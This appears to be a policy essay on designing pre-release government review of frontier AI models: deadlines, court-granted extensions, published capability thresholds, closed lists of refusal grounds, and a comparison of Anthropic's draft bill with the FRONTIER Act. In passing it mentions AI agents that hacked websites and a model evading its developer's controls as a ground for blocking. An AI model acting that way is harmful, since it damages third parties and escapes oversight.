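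With a fixed deadline, testers will sometimes run out of time. More staff would help, and the Knight Institute asked Congress for dedicated funding for this reason. Testers could also start earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for legislation that included embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would already know a model well when its developer submitted it.

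### When time runs out

The hardest choice is what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. Goldsmith and Hathaway would let the author publish. The Knight Institute's slightly weaker version would stop an agency that missed its deadline from punishing the author for skipping review, and would let the author get a court order requiring an answer within seven days. But an author who published could still be punished for revealing an actual secret. For AI models, De Mooy favours allowing release once the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

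Under release by default, an official worried about blame can no longer avoid it by doing nothing. Release by default also makes political interference harder. Bolton's opponents in the White House, for example, would have had to object openly to his book instead of not responding.

Refusal by default keeps a model from reaching the public before testing is finished. This matters more for models than for manuscripts, because a tester who is halfway through may not yet have tried the attack that works. Release by default could also backfire, because an office short of time might refuse every model it had not finished testing. A rule of release by default therefore has to require evidence for any refusal.

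A short extension that only a court can grant would deal with much of this problem. Before the deadline, the office could ask a judge for one extension of up to 14 days. It would have to name the unfinished test, present the evidence behind its concern, and explain why it needed more time. The judge would rule within three days, and the developer would delay release until then. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint of this kind while a court decides.

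A simple calculation shows when an extension is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the extra tests would reveal the danger, and *H* the harm that finding it would prevent. If the extension lasts *d* days and each day of delay costs *B*, the extension is worth granting when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B*.

If *p* is 1 percent, *q* is 50 percent and *H* is $10 billion, the extra tests are worth $50 million. If each day of delay costs $2 million, a 14-day extension costs $28 million, so the judge should grant it. But if the developer could limit the harm to $2 billion by withdrawing the model quickly, the tests would be worth only $10 million, and the judge should refuse the extension.

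These figures are invented, and no judge could measure the real ones precisely. But the calculation shows why open weights need different treatment from a hosted model. Nobody can recall weights once they are posted, so *H* stays high. Congress could allow a longer extension for open weights, or require the developer to offer the model through an API for a few weeks before posting the weights. The second option would reveal problems while the developer could still fix them, but a university or small company might not be able to afford the servers.

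Release by default, with this extension, is the better rule for hosted models. The choice is less clear for open weights and depends on whether judges will grant extensions on incomplete evidence.

### A published threshold and a closed list of grounds

A developer should be able to work out whether its model needs review. De Mooy points out that export rules have long made this possible for other technologies. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered controls, but kept its assessment methods secret.

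Officials could do the same for hacking ability. The rule might cover any model that completes at least half of a set of test network break-ins without human help, when testers spend up to a stated sum on computing. The government would publish the type of task, the threshold score and the budget, and keep only the specific tasks secret. A developer could then estimate its model's score but could not train the model on the answers.

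Some proposals instead use the amount of computation in training. According to De Mooy, the Great American AI Act, a broad bill in Congress, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows the amount before training ends. But more efficient methods or further training afterwards can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold, so computation is useful only as a first screen.

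Developers may design models to fall just below a published threshold, and the threshold will become outdated. The office therefore needs the power to change it, with enough notice that developers don't finish a model and then find it newly covered.

The grounds for refusal need limits too. Goldsmith and Hathaway once submitted an op-ed that criticised prepublication review and contained nothing classified. The Defense Department cleared it only on condition that they add a disclaimer that the views were their own. The condition was harmless, but it had nothing to do with protecting secrets. Without a closed list of grounds for refusal, an AI office could similarly attach conditions about a model's political answers.

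Anthropic has listed grounds for blocking a model in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

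A closed list can leave out real dangers. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch described the draft's risks as somewhat removed from the industry's recent problems, such as AI agents that hacked websites over the summer. None of those incidents appears to have come close to the draft's thresholds. Lower thresholds would cover more of them. Congress could also let the office add a ground to the list in an emergency. The new ground would lapse after 90 days unless Congress approved it.

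### One office, with reasons on record

A single office should decide, and its decision should bind the other agencies. Anthropic's draft comes close to this by forbidding any other "department, agency, or officer" to suspend a model. Other agencies would still test models and give advice, but they would have to object before the review deadline. After that, they could reopen a decision only with evidence that nobody had during the review.

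The rule would also have to cover export controls, because otherwise the Commerce Department could still restrict a cleared model. The drawback is that one office's mistake would bind everyone, as the Army Reserve's clearance of Shaffer's book would have done under such a rule. The rule must therefore require the deciding office to consult the agencies that know most about each danger.

Career officials should make the decision and record their reasons. The 2024 directive lets only people necessary to a review see a manuscript, and requires agencies to document why they approved or refused it. But it does not bar political appointees or require agencies to share those reasons with the author. The Knight Institute proposes that agencies give the author as full an explanation as secrecy allows and keep a more detailed classified record for the court.

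This rule weakens democratic accountability, because voters cannot remove a career official who makes a bad decision about a model that millions of people want to use. A cabinet secretary could have the power to overrule the official in a signed, written decision. That would give a judge a clear record of who changed the result and why, though it would not prevent political interference.

### A court that rules within days

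Authors rarely sue because lawsuits are slow and expensive. The Knight Institute proposes making the government go to court instead. An author would only have to give notice of an objection, and in urgent cases the agency would have five days to file suit. The proposal is based on a 2015 law on national security letters, which are FBI demands for records that often forbid the recipient to discuss them. If a recipient objects to this ban, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it.

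The Knight Institute also wants judges to weigh secrecy against the public's interest in disclosure, which Judge Wald thought they had no authority to do. Anthropic's draft bill would require similar weighing for AI models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public.

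Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would have to consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was large and imminent enough. But Calvin is right about the next step, where the judge would have to consider the downsides of blocking the model but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. A fairer rule would require the judge to consider both at that step.

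Judges would also need help with secret and technical evidence. In *Stillman*, the author's lawyer had no right to see the disputed passages. Few companies build the most capable models, so the government could give security clearances to two or three lawyers for each company before any dispute arose. It could also keep a list of cleared experts who worked for neither side, though they would be hard to find because AI companies employ so many of the best-qualified people.

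A panel of one judge and two such experts might work faster than an ordinary court. De Mooy asks only for an appeal to another government authority. That would be cheaper, but an authority inside the executive branch could have the same weakness as the CIA's internal appeals.

### Published statistics and an expiry date

The Knight Institute found that many agencies seemed unable to say how long their own reviews took. It proposed a public database showing when each manuscript arrived, its length, which agencies saw it, and when and how they answered. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. Unlike lawsuits, these figures would show how often review fails. But there are so few developers that even a total could reveal an unreleased model, so the office would have to leave each review out of the figures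 until the model's release or refusal was public.

The review law should also expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. Prepublication review kept growing partly because nobody had to vote to continue it. De Mooy suggests a similar rule, that the scheme lapse or need renewal if officials repeatedly fail to publish their reports. An expiry date could end even a scheme that was working well if Congress failed to renew it in time. A year's warning would reduce that risk.

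### How the main proposals compare

Anthropic's draft competes with the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on advanced AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's text came from the broader Great American AI Act.

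Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, puts the limit on provisional orders at about 45 days. Final orders could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew them. Wilful disobedience could lead to fines of up to $1 million for companies and prison sentences of up to ten years.

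| Proposal | Time limit | Grounds for refusal | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith and Hathaway | 30 days, then the author may publish | Classified information only | Not specified beyond a "swift" appeal |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | 3, 14 or 30 days, then no punishment for skipping review | Properly classified information learned on the job | The government sues, within five days if urgent |
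| Mark and Scher | A prompt decision | Clear standards | The government must justify a refusal |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Three listed causes, with a minimum level of harm | Only a judge can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Provisional orders lapse after about 45 days | Imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary acts first, and courts must move fast |

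The FRONTIER Act is better suited to an emergency because an official can act before a judge reviews the case. But a secretary who kept renewing 90-day orders could keep a model offline until it was obsolete. Anthropic's draft prevents this but would be slower in an emergency. A compromise would let the secretary stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after five days unless the government had gone to court.

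The two bills also differ on who tests the models. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers undergo continuing assessment by licensed independent organisations. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by developers. Hashim reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. Hashim also criticised the draft because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. Anthropic had an obvious interest in weak government powers, since the government had restricted its models that summer. After the criticism, it said it would revise the bill's language on overriding state laws.

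Amodei's November outline concentrates on what developers must do. Besides embedded evaluators, its principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the most advanced development. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Although a mandatory wait is a deliberate delay, it could fit with strict deadlines for reviewers if the two periods ran at the same time. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

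In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Bot Mutiny reports that Democrat Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

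### What needs a new law

The president could introduce several of these features immediately, because publishing a threshold, assigning the work to career officials, recording reasons and releasing statistics don't require a statute. The president could also order agencies to respect a deadline and accept one office's decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the current framework.

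But a later president could cancel such an order, which is why Goldsmith and Hathaway prefer legislation to reform prepublication review. Even instructions from Congress may achieve little if they aren't legally binding. The House intelligence committee asked for a common policy on prepublication review in 2016, a year before the joint request. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022) quotes an official who promised in November 2018 that the policy was "forthcoming", but it took almost six more years.

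Congress would have to pass a law to make review compulsory, limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls, and give developers a fast hearing in court. Mark and Scher argue that no agency now has the power to license AI models. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its powers.

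Congress would also need to let the office change its rules quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. Updating a threshold could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. They recommend exempting the office from these steps, but that would remove the public's chance to object. A shorter comment period of perhaps two weeks would preserve some of that chance.

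The Constitution may not require all four of Mark and Scher's safeguards, since courts demand less of licensing rules that are unrelated to a speaker's message. But Vagle's argument for including protections anyway applies here too, because a developer needs a deadline and a hearing whether or not its model counts as speech.

### Two agencies disagree on day 25

Suppose a developer submits a hosted model on day 0 and hopes to release it on day 30. By day 25, CAISI is satisfied with the model's safeguards. But the NSA has gotten the model to break into a test version of a power company's control system in two of 50 attempts, and wants three more weeks of testing.

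| Day | Under the 2026 arrangement | Under the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the government access, but no published rule says when the 30 days begin | The office confirms that the submission is complete, and one clock starts for all agencies |
| 25 | No published rule says whether CAISI or the NSA prevails | Both agencies give the office their evidence in writing |
| 27 | The developer may not know that the agencies disagree | A career official decides and sends the developer the reasons |
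| 30 | On paper the developer may go ahead with trusted partners, but officials can press it to wait | The developer may release the model unless the office has asked a judge for an extension |
| 33 | The talks continue, with no deadline | The judge grants or refuses the extension |
| 44 | The talks may still be going on | The extension ends, and the office clears the model or asks the judge to block it |
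| 51 | There is still no date by which officials must decide | The judge rules |

Under the 2026 arrangement, the developer has to guess how officials will react. If it releases the model on day 30, the Commerce Department could demand an export licence within hours, as it did with Fable 5. If it waits, officials don't have to tell it what evidence would end the delay. The developer will probably negotiate, perhaps by offering the model only to customers officials approve.

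Under the improved design, the official could side with CAISI on day 27, and the NSA would have to accept the release. If the official sided with the NSA, the office would have to persuade a judge that two successes in 50 attempts justified more testing. The NSA would then get 14 days instead of the 21 it wanted, so it would have to run its most important tests first. To block the model after that, the office would have to prove one of the listed dangers.

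This process could take three weeks longer than the developer had planned, whereas GPT-5.6 waited two weeks under an informal deal. A developer on good terms with officials might therefore prefer the 2026 arrangement. The improved design would help most when the developer lacked such influence or when officials had no good reason to object.

The judge could also wrongly refuse the extension. If the NSA later found that the attack worked reliably, the office could return with the new evidence and ask for an order withdrawing the model. By then, some users might already have carried out the attack.
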